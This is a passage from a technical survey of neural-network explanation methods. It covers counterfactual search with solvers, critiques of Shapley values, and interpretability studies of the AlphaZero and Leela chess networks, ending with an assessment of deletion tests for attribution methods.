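Moore and colleagues tested CADEX on a network with one hidden layer of 15 neurons, trained on 800 German loan applications. They ran it ten times per applicant, each time skipping more of the columns with the largest gradients, and for most applicants it found at least three or four explanations. For every woman the network refused, they could produce a counterfactual that changed her sex to male, and they concluded that the network was biased. These counterfactuals are limited evidence of bias because they change several features at once. In their printed example, the applicant's sex changes along with a higher age, a longer employment history, different property and a lower instalment rate. Changing only the applicant's sex, or reversing only that change in the counterfactual, would test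 the effect of sex directly.

The same problem affects Moore and colleagues' comparison of CADEX with SHAP. In over 93% of cases, at least one feature that CADEX changed had a SHAP score of 0, which they take to mean that SHAP misses important features. But CADEX doesn't check that each change was necessary, so some of those zeros may be correct.

### Enumerating the categories

*Interpreting Neural Network Judgments via Minimal, Stable, and Symbolic Corrections* (Zhang, Solar-Lezama and Singh, 2018) avoids fractional values for the categorical features by fixing them at each valid combination in turn and searching over only the real-valued features.

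Within one combination, a ReLU network is linear wherever the same units are active. The method finds a first counterfactual with a gradient search and records which units are active there. Linear inequalities then describe the region of all inputs that have the same active units and get the desired decision. The method moves from this region to neighbouring ones by switching one unit at a time, and uses linear programming to check that the shared boundary contains counterfactuals. Finally, it fits a simple shape, such as a triangle, inside these regions.

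The result is a range of counterfactuals instead of a single point. For the applicant (1, 0.8), the full range would be every income below 0.5 if $b = 1$ and every income if $b = 0$. A range suits real-valued features better than a sufficient reason, which fixes income at exactly 0.8 even though any verified income of 0.5 or more leads to approval.

Every point in the returned shape changes the decision, but the shape may not be the nearest, and the method can miss counterfactuals that exist. Zhang and colleagues tried it on 100 rejected inputs for each of three networks:

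| Network | ReLUs | Inputs with an explanation | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage applications | 1,000 | 85 | 20 minutes |
| Theorem proving | 800 | 81 | 2 minutes |
| Drawings of a cat | 4,096 | 75 | 13 minutes |

The number of regions can double with each additional unit, so the search stops after 100 regions. For one mortgage application, raising the limit to 2,000 made the shape almost nine times larger but increased the time from 2 to 28 minutes.

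Categorical features multiply the computation again. The only categorical feature that could change in the mortgage experiment was property type, which had five options. Ten yes/no fields would require 1,024 searches, one for each combination of values.

### Solvers with guarantees

A solver can search all combinations without listing them one by one. MACE, from Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, translates the whole network into a logical formula. For a ReLU with argument $z$ and output $\hat z$, the formula is

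$$(\hat z = z \text{ and } z \ge 0) \quad \text{or} \quad (\hat z = 0 \text{ and } z < 0)$$

Further clauses require each one-hot group to contain a single 1, hold unchangeable features fixed, and keep the new input within distance $\delta$ of the original. A solver then either finds an input that satisfies all the clauses or proves that none exists.

MACE narrows down $\delta$ by repeated halving. Suppose the distance in the gated example is the average of the changes in $b$ and $r$. The nearest counterfactual for (1, 0.8) is then just over 0.15 away. The solver finds a counterfactual within 0.5 and within 0.25, proves there is none within 0.125, finds one within 0.1875, and so on. Ten checks locate the distance to within 0.001. The solver has then also proved that no valid counterfactual lies within the largest $\delta$ for which it found none.

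Tests of MACE used a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons and 500 people from each of three data sets. MACE's counterfactuals were closer to each person's original record than the nearest real record with the opposite decision, by 93% on US census data and 96% on credit data, but by only 3% on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending.

Valid changes can still be useless as advice. For a random forest trained on the census data, a fifth of the nearest counterfactuals required a different age, and forbidding changes to age doubled the distance on average. Rules like this are easy to add with a solver.

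The difficulty is the "or" in each ReLU's formula, which can force the solver to consider both cases. According to Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, the logic solver might never finish even with about 20 neurons. They use mixed-integer programming instead, which minimises the distance subject to linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable $a$ that is 0 or 1, and if its argument $z$ always lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, the constraints are

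$$\hat z \ge 0, \quad \hat z \ge z, \quad \hat z \le u\,a, \quad \hat z \le z - l\,(1 - a)$$

Setting $a = 1$ forces $\hat z = z$, and setting $a = 0$ forces $\hat z = 0$. Tight bounds help the solver rule out cases early. In the gated example, the bounds are $l = -M$ and $u = 1$, so a large $M$ makes them loose. In a larger network, weights like $M$ could therefore slow the search but would not change the answer.

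On networks with two layers of ten neurons, this approach was faster than DiCE, a gradient-based method, and found closer counterfactuals. DiCE scaled better on larger networks for the census and credit data. The guarantee did not always hold in practice, because rounding errors build up in deep networks. In tests on COMPAS networks with increasing numbers of layers, Mohammadi and colleagues' two mixed-integer versions found valid counterfactuals for 99.1% and 93.7% of people on average, compared with 96.4% for DiCE.

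These experiments date from 2018 to 2020, so their network sizes are not a current limit. But the underlying problem of verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst case.

The same solvers can find sufficient reasons. One starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time, using the solver to check whether the decision can now change. If it can, the feature is fixed again. This takes one check per feature. A gradient search can't replace the solver, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that there is none.

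### The price of a flip

Finding the nearest counterfactual requires comparing a flip with a real-valued change, which again raises the problem of comparing units. Karimi and colleagues assign a distance of 1 to a change of category, and for a real-valued feature they divide the change by the feature's range. At (1, 0.8), the counterfactual that lowers income is then at distance 0.3 and the one that flips $b$ is at distance 1, so the nearest counterfactual changes income. It would change $b$ only if a flip were assigned a distance below 0.3.

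This distance measure favours changes to real-valued features. Moving one from the bottom of its range to the top adds no more distance than a single flip, so a flip can be strictly nearest only when no change to a single real-valued feature would work. An outlier strengthens the effect. If one applicant in the data earned ten times as much as the next-highest earner, the range would be ten times wider and the same fall in income would add 0.03 to the distance.

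Zhang and colleagues use the same penalty of 1 for changing a category, and defend it for mortgages because a different property type means buying a different property. Their mortgage explanations had an average total penalty of 0.31, so at most 26 of the 85 can have changed the property type. A penalty of 1 would be far too high for a box that the applicant can tick in a minute. CADEX has no explicit penalty, but its threshold of 0.2 has a similar effect, since a lower threshold makes category changes easier.

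#### Searches that favour numerical features

The search procedure can add its own bias. *TABCF* (Panagiotou, Heurich and colleagues, 2024) compared counterfactual methods on up to 1,000 people with an unfavourable decision in each of five financial and census data sets. The table gives the average share of categorical and numerical features that each method changed.

| Method | Categorical, all five data sets | Numerical, all five | Categorical, US census | Numerical, US census |
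|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 18% | 85% | 2% | 78% |
| REVISE | 25% | 98% | 19% | 99% |
| CCHVAE | 29% | 100% | 23% | 100% |
| TABCF | 27% | 83% | 33% | 54% |

On the census data, 94% of DiCE's changes were to numerical features, although only four of the 12 features are numerical. An older method by Wachter and colleagues holds categorical features fixed by design, so it changes only numerical ones.

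Panagiotou and colleagues attribute this to rounding after each step. A small gradient step might move a one-hot group from (1, 0, 0) to (0.95, 0.05, 0), and rounding then returns it to (1, 0, 0), so the category never changes. Small steps in a numerical feature, however, accumulate. DiCE also penalises groups that don't sum to 1, which opposes the first step. The problem should affect CADEX less because it rounds only the copy it tests, but the study did not include CADEX.

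TABCF trains an autoencoder that turns each record into a list of continuous numbers and back, then searches over those numbers for counterfactuals. The decoder gives the network exact one-hot groups but uses a smooth approximation of them to compute gradients.

The claim that TABCF favours neither numerical nor categorical features rests mainly on the census data. On the other four data sets it changed between 86% and 99% of the numerical features, and averaged over all five it changed slightly fewer categorical features than CCHVAE. The measure also counts any numerical change, however small, and an autoencoder rarely reproduces a number exactly. Equal use of both types isn't necessarily right either, since a network may depend mostly on numerical features. A better test would compare each method with an exact solver that uses the same distance, which would separate bias in the search from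 the effect of how much a categorical change adds to the distance.

### Irrelevant features with high Shapley values

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) also use sufficient reasons to criticize Shapley values in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. A feature is *relevant* to a decision if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. For the refused applicant (0, 0.8), income is irrelevant because the bank refuses every unverified applicant. They argue that a sound score should be 0 for irrelevant features and nonzero for relevant ones.

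Shapley values don't meet this standard. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and suppose that half of all applicants are verified and incomes are spread evenly. The average decision is 1/4. Fixing income at 0.8 raises it to 1/2, and fixing $b = 0$ lowers it to 0, whatever the income. The marginal score of income is therefore

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\right) + \tfrac12\,(0 - 0) = \tfrac18$$

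An irrelevant feature can even have the largest Shapley value in magnitude. Marques-Silva and Huang use a classifier with four binary inputs that outputs 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. The only sufficient reason is that $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all 0, so $x_1$ is irrelevant. With all inputs equally likely, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 0.172, and the other three have −0.120 each.

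They then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary variables, each at all 16 inputs. In the table, "outranks" means "has a larger absolute score than".

| Problem | Functions with at least one case | Share of all function–input pairs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a nonzero score | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
| A relevant feature scores 0 | 11.9% | 4% |
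| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.2% |

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports that in a published medical decision tree with features such as vomiting and neck stiffness, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for 151 of 768 inputs. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) finds the same problems in regression models.

One reply is that the two methods measure different things. A marginal Shapley value measures how a feature changes the expected output while other features are still unknown. In the four-input classifier, learning that $x_1 = 0$ doubles the chance that the output is 1, from 3/16 to 3/8, so the positive score for $x_1$ is correct in that sense. The Shapley axioms guarantee a score of 0 only for a feature that never affects the output, and $x_1$ affects it at some inputs.

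The critics can answer that people were told something stronger. Marques-Silva and Huang quote an early paper on Shapley explanations, which says that a feature with no influence "on the prediction" gets 0. Someone who reads the scores that way will be misled. Marques-Silva and Huang also reject the defence that $x_1$'s score differs in sign from the others', because $x_1$ helps neither to produce the decision nor to change it.

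Relevance has its own weaknesses, since it is all or nothing and can depend on inputs outside the observed support. Suppose that an insurer's network reads the health form with the two smoking fields and refuses heavy smokers. For someone who smokes twenty a day, the yes/no field is relevant if and only if the network would accept a *non-smoker* who smokes twenty a day. No such person exists, so the data don't determine the answer. Adding the rule that non-smokers smoke no cigarettes removes this dependence, because smoking twenty a day then implies being a smoker.

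The critics have begun to propose repairs. In 2023, Huang and Marques-Silva thought that a corrected Shapley value would be hard to compute even for a class of circuits whose ordinary Shapley values are easy to compute. *The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the fault to $v(S)$, the quantity that the Shapley formula divides, and proposes a replacement. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) also changes $v(S)$ and describes a simple modification to the SHAP software that corrects some of the problems. The group still objects to the standard version, and in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) call the adoption of Shapley values a prime example of a provable lack of rigour. A talk by Marques-Silva (2026), *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presents a successor named nuSHAP.

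A simple way to make Shapley values respect relevance is to set $v(S) = 1$ if the features in $S$ fix the decision and $v(S) = 0$ otherwise. In the gated example this gives:

| Applicant $(b, r)$ | Score for $b$ | Score for $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8) | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0, 0.8) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0.3) | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 0.3) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

These scores depend neither on $M$ nor on how many applicants are verified. But they are the same for verified incomes of 0.51 and 1, although only the applicant with 0.51 is close to refusal. They are also slow to compute, because checking whether even one of the $2^n$ sets fixes a network's decision can require a solver.

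## Statistics over real inputs and readings of hidden activations

Exact search over valid inputs is infeasible for a network like AlphaZero's, which takes 7,616 numbers as input and has 20 layers. It takes less computation to run the network on positions from real games, without changing anything, and measure which inputs tend to accompany which activations (the numbers the hidden units produce). McGrath and colleagues used this method to relate AlphaZero's hidden units to the pieces on the board. Other researchers have removed pieces, hidden them from the network, or altered the activations directly.

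### Covariance between pieces and activations

McGrath and colleagues decided against gradients because, apart from a move counter, the inputs are binary and the network had never seen an input away from the corners of the cube. (Their description of the input lists two move counters, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Instead, they computed the covariance between each input $x_j$ and each activation $z$:

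$$\mathrm{cov}(z, x_j) = \mathbb{E}[z\,x_j] - \mathbb{E}[z]\,\mathbb{E}[x_j]$$

They estimated these averages from 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. Every position is a valid input, so the result doesn't depend on what the network does between the corners.

Each layer has 16,384 activations, 256 for each square of the board. Each activation's covariances with the piece inputs form 12 maps, one for each type and colour of piece. McGrath and colleagues draw all 12 maps on one board, using more opaque pieces for higher covariances.

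The examples are activations that belong to the square e4. In the first layer, most of the maps show small groups of pieces around e4. A few activations there respond to a way of moving rather than a particular piece, such as either a bishop or a queen on a certain square. Some features persist through the network. For example, one activation responds to opposing pawns in the centre, and its map looks much the same in all 20 layers. Another responds first to an opposing light-squared bishop in the centre, later to an opposing pawn on e4, and finally to a knight on c3, which attacks e4.

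McGrath and colleagues set negative covariances to zero in their maps, so a map can't show that an activation is high when a piece is absent. They describe one first-layer activation as responding to three pieces on d3, e3 and f3 with the six squares in front of them empty. On the map, those six squares look the same as squares that don't matter. The maps also leave out the move counters. McGrath and colleagues scale each map so that its highest value is 1, which makes a weak relationship look as strong as a close one.

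### What the covariance measures

Suppose that a bit equals 1 in a share $p$ of positions, and that the activation averages $m_1$ in those positions and $m_0$ in the others. Then $\mathbb{E}[z\,x_j] = p\,m_1$ and $\mathbb{E}[z] = p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0$, so

$$\mathrm{cov}(z, x_j) = p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ shrinks the covariance for rare pieces. If an activation is 3 higher on average when a piece is on its square, the covariance is 0.75 for a piece that is there in half of all positions and 0.03 for one that is there in 1%. The rarer piece would be almost invisible on the map. Dividing by $p(1-p)$ corrects this. Even the rarer piece appears in 14,000 of the 1.4 million positions, which is enough for a good estimate.

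A harder problem is that $m_1 - m_0$ compares different positions. Let $z_1$ and $z_0$ be the activations after someone sets the bit to 1 or 0 and leaves the rest of the board alone. Then

$$m_1 - m_0 = \mathbb{E}[z_1 - z_0 \mid x_j = 1] + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[z_0 \mid x_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[z_0 \mid x_j = 0]\bigr)$$

The first term is the average flip effect in positions that contain the piece. The bracketed term is the difference that would remain if the piece were removed, because positions that contain it also differ in other ways.

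The AlphaZero map for a first-layer activation that responds to pieces on d3, e3 and f3 also shows rooks on a1 and a8. A first-layer filter covers only a 3 × 3 block of squares, so the activation at e4 can't depend on either rook. McGrath and colleagues explain that the pattern occurs mainly in certain openings, when the rooks are still in their corners. The filter size rules out the rooks here, but activations in later layers can depend on the whole board, so the map alone can't distinguish pieces that affect an activation from pieces that tend to appear alongside them.

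Removing the rook, running the network again and comparing the activations would separate the two. A position has at most 32 pieces, so testing each one takes at most 33 evaluations. Removing a piece leaves an empty square, which is a valid encoding, although a board without a king is illegal. Adding a piece to an occupied square isn't valid.

Covariance can also miss inputs that affect an activation. If the activation is 1 when exactly one of two pieces is present and 0 otherwise, and each piece is independently present half the time, its covariance with each piece's input is 0.

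In the gated example, with half of all applicants verified and incomes spread evenly and independent of verification, the output's covariance is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.125$ with $b$ and $0.5 \times 1/12 \approx 0.042$ with $r$. These numbers are the same for every $M$. But if the form records income on a scale from 0 to 100, the covariance with income becomes 4.2, which is larger than the covariance with verification. The same applies to AlphaZero's move counters. Correlations avoid this problem, since they are 0.77 for $b$ and 0.45 for $r$ on either scale. But if a second box always matches $b$, it gets the same correlation as $b$ even if the network ignores it. Both measures also describe the whole data set, so they can't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant.

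### Probes for human concepts

A concept such as king safety may be spread over many activations. To look for such concepts, McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple models that predict a concept from all the activations in one layer. Their concepts include the components of the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and 116 functions of their own, such as whether a player has both bishops. For a concept with value $c_n$ in position $n$ and a layer with activations $z_n$, the probe minimises

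$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(w \cdot z_n + w_0 - c_n\bigr)^2 + \lambda\bigl(\lVert w \rVert_1 + |w_0|\bigr)$$

The penalty sets most of the weights to zero, which makes it harder for the probe to compute the concept itself. For yes/no concepts, a logistic function turns the prediction into a probability. McGrath and colleagues trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on others. They repeated this for every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training.

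Many concepts became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. From step 64,000, probes on the tenth and later layers explained more than 75% of the variance in Stockfish's total score. For some concepts, including threats, accuracy peaked in an early layer and fell in later ones, which suggests that the network uses them as intermediate results.

In all 12 of the largest errors in which the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. The evaluation function doesn't need to account for this because Stockfish's search follows captures to the end.

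Hammersborg and Strümke (2023, *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*) repeated the probing on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and got very similar results for the eight concepts they tested.

McGrath and colleagues note that a successful probe establishes only a correlation. The network may represent something that usually accompanies the concept, and testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the two also occur together there. A failed probe is also ambiguous. For example, if the network marks a capturable queen on whichever square it occupies, a sparse probe may read only the squares where this happens often and miss the rest. McGrath and colleagues suggest changing the activations that a probe reads and observing the effect later in the network, but warn that this could push the network into states it never reaches in play.

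#### Matrix factorisation

Probes find only the concepts that someone thought to test, so McGrath and colleagues also used non-negative matrix factorisation, which finds recurring patterns without labels. It approximates the 256 activations at each square as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns, or factors, with no negative numbers in the weights or factors. They fitted 36 factors per layer to 10,000 positions, for a total of 720 factors.

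Some of these factors have a clear meaning. Factors for diagonal moves cover up to three squares in the first layer and longer distances in later ones, as the filters pass information across the board. A factor in the third layer counts how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. But most factors in the later layers remain unexplained. Interpreting the maps also requires assuming that the activations at a square describe that square and its surroundings, which the architecture encourages but doesn't guarantee. McGrath and colleagues would regard an interpretation as settled only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input.

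### Removing pieces

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) presents SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), which removes one piece at a time and measures how this affects the move a chess program chose. SARFA needs only the program's estimate $Q(s, a)$ of how good each move $a$ is in position $s$.

Earlier methods scored a piece by the change in the value of the position, in the probabilities of all moves, or in the value of the chosen move. A queen then scores highly almost everywhere, because losing her makes every move worse. SARFA first turns the values into shares. For the chosen move $\hat a$,

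$$P(s, \hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s, \hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s, a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s, \hat a) - P(s', \hat a)$$

where $s'$ is the position without the piece and the sum covers the moves that are legal in both positions. If removing the queen lowers every value by the same amount, $\Delta p$ is 0.

A piece can also have a high $\Delta p$ because its removal makes some other move attractive. To reduce the scores of such pieces, SARFA computes the shares of the remaining moves without $\hat a$, measures how much these shares change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$, and combines the two quantities:

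$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

A small example shows how well this works. Suppose a program chooses a move worth 2 over two others worth 1 each.

| Effect of removing the piece | Values afterwards | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All moves get worse by 5 | −3, −4, −4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The chosen move gets worse | 0, 1, 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
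| Another move gets better | 2, 4, 1 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

The piece in the last row doesn't affect the value of the chosen move, yet it scores almost as much as the piece in the row above. The correction works better if the program uses a finer unit for its values. Tripling all the values, for example, changes the last two scores to 0.94 and 0.72. The scores therefore depend on the unit of $Q$, although the unit doesn't affect which move the program plays. The formula also needs a rule for pieces whose removal makes the chosen move more attractive, since a negative $\Delta p$ can take the score far outside the range 0 to 1.

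#### Puzzles and players

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA on 100 chess puzzles with a single correct move. Three experts rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and a piece counted as important if most of them marked it. SARFA's scores separated these pieces from the others with an AUC of 0.92, better than two earlier methods. This result didn't change when Puri and colleagues first removed a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant.

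They also gave 15 puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000, with or without a map:

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 77.5 s |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67.0 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.8% | 71.0 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.6% | 102.3 s |

Puri and colleagues write that the maps of Iyer and colleagues were slightly better than no map, but these figures show that players did much worse with those maps than with none.

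Both tests measure whether a map highlights the pieces that matter in chess. A map that marks the pieces in the solution is a useful hint, even if the program found the move another way. The tests provide little evidence about neural networks because the experiments used Stockfish, which combines a heuristic evaluation with search. Puri and colleagues show only example maps for neural networks.

Removing pieces one at a time has other limits, most of which Puri and colleagues acknowledge. The method can't score an empty square, although an open file may be the reason for a move. They never remove a king, so kings get no score. If two rooks guard the same square and either would be enough, removing one changes nothing, so both score 0. The resulting boards are otherwise valid but may be unlike any position from a real game.

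### Hiding pieces during training

Hammersborg and Strümke object that removing even one piece can turn a position into a completely different one. They also tried GradCAM, a popular gradient-based method for images, and found its maps hard to trust, since a chess network is unlikely to ignore all the pieces the maps leave unmarked. Their alternative is to train a network that works with hidden pieces from the start.

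A second network, the masker, takes the position as input and assigns a probability to each of the 768 piece inputs. It then samples each input independently, keeping it with that probability and otherwise setting it to 0. The chess network receives only the result. The two networks train together to reproduce the move probabilities of an existing Leela network, with a penalty on the sum of the masker's probabilities, so the masker learns to remove inputs the chess network doesn't need. Keeping or removing an input is a discrete choice with no useful gradient, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which replaces that gradient with an approximation.

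All the piece inputs stay at 0 or 1, and the chess network is trained on boards with hidden pieces, so such boards are not new to it. The method also guarantees that the chess network can't use a piece it doesn't receive, which Hammersborg and Strümke present as an advantage over other saliency methods.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the masker still sees every piece. In a mate-in-one puzzle, the masker gave a low probability to the king about to be mated. Hammersborg and Strümke suspect that the chess network could guess where the king was, because a king and rook often stand together in that corner. When they moved the king to a less usual square, its probability rose. The masker can also pass on information through its choice of what to hide. For instance, it could leave one pawn visible when a capture is good and a different pawn when the capture is bad. Hammersborg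 and Strümke concede that the penalty may encourage the networks to obscure information instead of removing it.

The masks don't provide scores for empty squares either. Hammersborg and Strümke colour an empty square by the highest probability of any piece type there. But an absent piece is already a 0, so hiding it doesn't change the chess network's input, and the colour doesn't measure anything the network receives.

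The method explains a new network trained to imitate the original, and the two may rely on different chess pieces. In one puzzle, the masker mostly hid the bishop that had to make the winning move, and the new network seems to have missed the move. Training was also often unstable.

### Activation patching in Leela

Another way to intervene is to change the activations inside the network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether Leela considers future moves when it picks the next one without search. The version they studied is a 15-layer transformer with a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares.

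Activation patching works as follows:

1. Run the network on a puzzle and store its output.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, that makes the best move a bad one. Discard the change if the new position is illegal.
3. Run the network on the changed board and store its activations.
4. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed board.
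5. Measure how far the log odds of the best move fall.

Both boards are valid inputs, but the combined activations in step 4 may be a state that no board produces. Patching the changed square before the first layer is the same as changing the input at that square, and patching in later layers shows where the effect of that change has moved.

Many changes to a position would spoil the best move for obvious reasons, for example by placing an enemy pawn where it can capture the moved piece. Jenner and colleagues therefore chose changes that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected a much weaker network. They used 22,500 puzzles that Leela could solve and the weaker network couldn't.

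In the early layers, patching mattered most at the changed square, and in the last layers at the square where the best move lands. In the layers between, it mattered most at the square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply. Patching that square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the best move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the 61 other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe could also predict this future move from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random weights.

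This is stronger evidence than a probe or a covariance alone, because changing the activations changed the output. It applies to difficult puzzles with one clear solution, many of which involve sacrifices. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

#### Reading a concept and relying on it

Later work on Leela shows why it helps to combine probes with interventions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found effects of the player's moves up to the seventh move in the sequence, counting both sides. Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no clear effect of its own. The network may use this information indirectly or hardly at all.

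Information may affect a network's output without determining it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's output stage to the activations of each layer to see which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output did not. In these puzzles, probes could still decode the future move with up to 79% accuracy, and patching that move's square still lowered the odds of the right move. The late layers favoured safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations away from this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

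A single activation often has no clear meaning. To address this, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, trained replacement layers that express Leela's computation through many features, few of which are active at once. Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Features from the two kinds of layer averaged 4.15 and 3.73, compared with 2.05 for ordinary hidden units.

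Because the inputs are discrete and the rules exact, Lin and colleagues could also check their interpretations with a program. One feature is active exactly where the opponent has a knight. Another marks the square the chosen move starts from. This description fits 88% of its activations, but the feature is active on only 1.7% of such squares. So even when a description fits a feature well, the feature may be only a small part of how the network represents the concept. To find out which features matter for a move, they removed each one and measured how much the move's probability changed.

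### Attention weights in place of gradients

The same question about readings of hidden activations arises with tables of patient data. *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* averages gradient scores with attention weights, on the grounds that gradients are undefined for categorical features.

Its network is a transformer that turns each feature into a list of numbers called a token. In each layer, an additional token takes in a weighted average of information from all the tokens. These attention weights are never negative and sum to 1. The network turns the additional token's final state into a short summary of the patient, $z$.

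The pipeline fits a small decision tree to the summaries, which gives rules such as "$z_5 > 0.44$ and $z_{11} \le -0.21$". To translate a rule into clinical terms, it scores each numeric feature by $|\partial z_j / \partial x_m| \cdot |x_m|$, averaged over the coordinates in the rule. It also scores every feature by its attention weight, averaged over the three layers. It then combines the two lists, keeps the five highest-ranked features, and fits a tree of depth at most two to predict which patients the original rule covers. The example rule becomes "glucose above 127.5 and body mass index above 29.8".

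In five of six data sets, the translated rules did better than rules fitted directly to the features. On a survey of 253,680 people, for example, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 0.76 for the translated rules and 0.53 for the directly fitted ones. These results don't validate the attention scores, because there was no comparison with features chosen by gradients alone, by attention alone or at random. The ranking was stable across four network sizes, but that check used a diabetes data set whose eight features are all numeric.

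The way the pipeline combines the lists biases the scores toward numeric features. Each list sums to 1, and only numeric features have gradient scores. If a missing gradient score counts as 0, averaging the lists gives the numeric features at least half of the total. If a network had nine categorical features and one numeric feature that it barely used, the numeric feature would still score at least 0.5.

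#### Can a weight stand in for an effect?

An attention layer can approximate the gated example. Let the gathering token average two values, 0 from the token for $b$ and $r$ from the token for $r$. The token for $r$ always has a relevance of 0, and the token for $b$ has a relevance of −5 if the gate is open and 5 if it is closed. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. With $r = 0.5$:

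| Gate | Attention to $b$ | Attention to $r$ | Output | Size of the flip effect of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.497 | 0.493 |
| Closed | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.493 |

When the gate is open, $b$ receives almost no attention, and when it is closed, $b$ receives nearly all of it. The effect of $b$ is the same size in both cases, and closing an open gate would remove nearly the whole output. The attention weight on $b$ therefore shows whether the gate is open rather than how much $b$ affects the output.

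Attention weights can mislead in simpler ways too. If a token has the same value and weight for "yes" and "no", switching the answer has no effect, however large the weight. A token with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5 contributes as much as one with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1. Weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish evidence for a diagnosis from evidence against it. After the first layer, each token contains information from the other features, so attention to the token for smoking may reflect age.

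Lin and colleagues avoid part of this problem by multiplying each weight by the value that the token passes on. This accounts for differences in the size of the values but doesn't capture the gate's effect. The token for $b$ passes on 0, so its product is 0 whether the gate is open or closed. The token affects the output only by changing the weight on $r$.

In Leela, a trained chess network, Jenner and colleagues found an attention head that carries information from the square of the player's next move to the square of the current one. The head has 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares, and they sum to 64. Setting the one weight between these two squares to zero lowered the log odds of the best move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero, which sum to at least 63, had a much smaller effect. In the puzzles where the opponent's reply landed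 on a different square from the player's move, zeroing the other 4,095 had the larger effect, and the size of a weight predicts neither result.

*From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules* acknowledges that attention isn't a sufficient explanation on its own and treats it as one of two signals, but attention is the only signal the pipeline has for categorical features. One could easily add a direct measurement by switching the category, rerunning the network and recording the absolute change in $z_j$. A feature with four options would need three extra runs per patient. The result is in the same unit as the gradient score for numeric features, so there is no need to normalise the two lists separately.

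## Tests of attribution methods against known answers

The correct attribution for a trained network is not known, so researchers test attribution methods in one of two ways. Some alter the inputs that a method ranks highly and record how the prediction changes, but the altered inputs can be unlike anything in the training data. Others build a task or a network whose workings they know and compare the method's scores with a reference answer. Which method performs best can depend on the reference answer they choose.

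### Deletion tests

A deletion test scores a ranking higher if the prediction falls quickly when its top features are replaced. Niwarthana and colleagues used two replacement protocols in their genotype study because the result depends on the replacement. Even for the linear model $2b + 3r$ at $b = 1$, $r = 0.5$, different replacements give different rankings. Replacing $b$ with 0 changes the output by 2 and replacing $r$ with 0 changes it by 1.5, so $b$ should rank first. If the test adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature, the average change is 1 for $b$ and 1.5 for $r$, so $r$ should rank first.

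Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the optimal attribution method for a linear model depends on how the test changes the features. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are optimal if the test replaces features with zero, while gradient saliency is optimal if it adds uniform noise. A test that replaces features with zero therefore favours methods that also compare the input with zero.

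They found the same instability in a standard image classifier, where the ranking of more than 15 methods changed with the choice of replacement. Insertion tests, which start from a fully replaced image, ranked the methods more consistently. But 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, so the test may mainly measure how quickly a method's ordering of pixels makes the image resemble the training data again.

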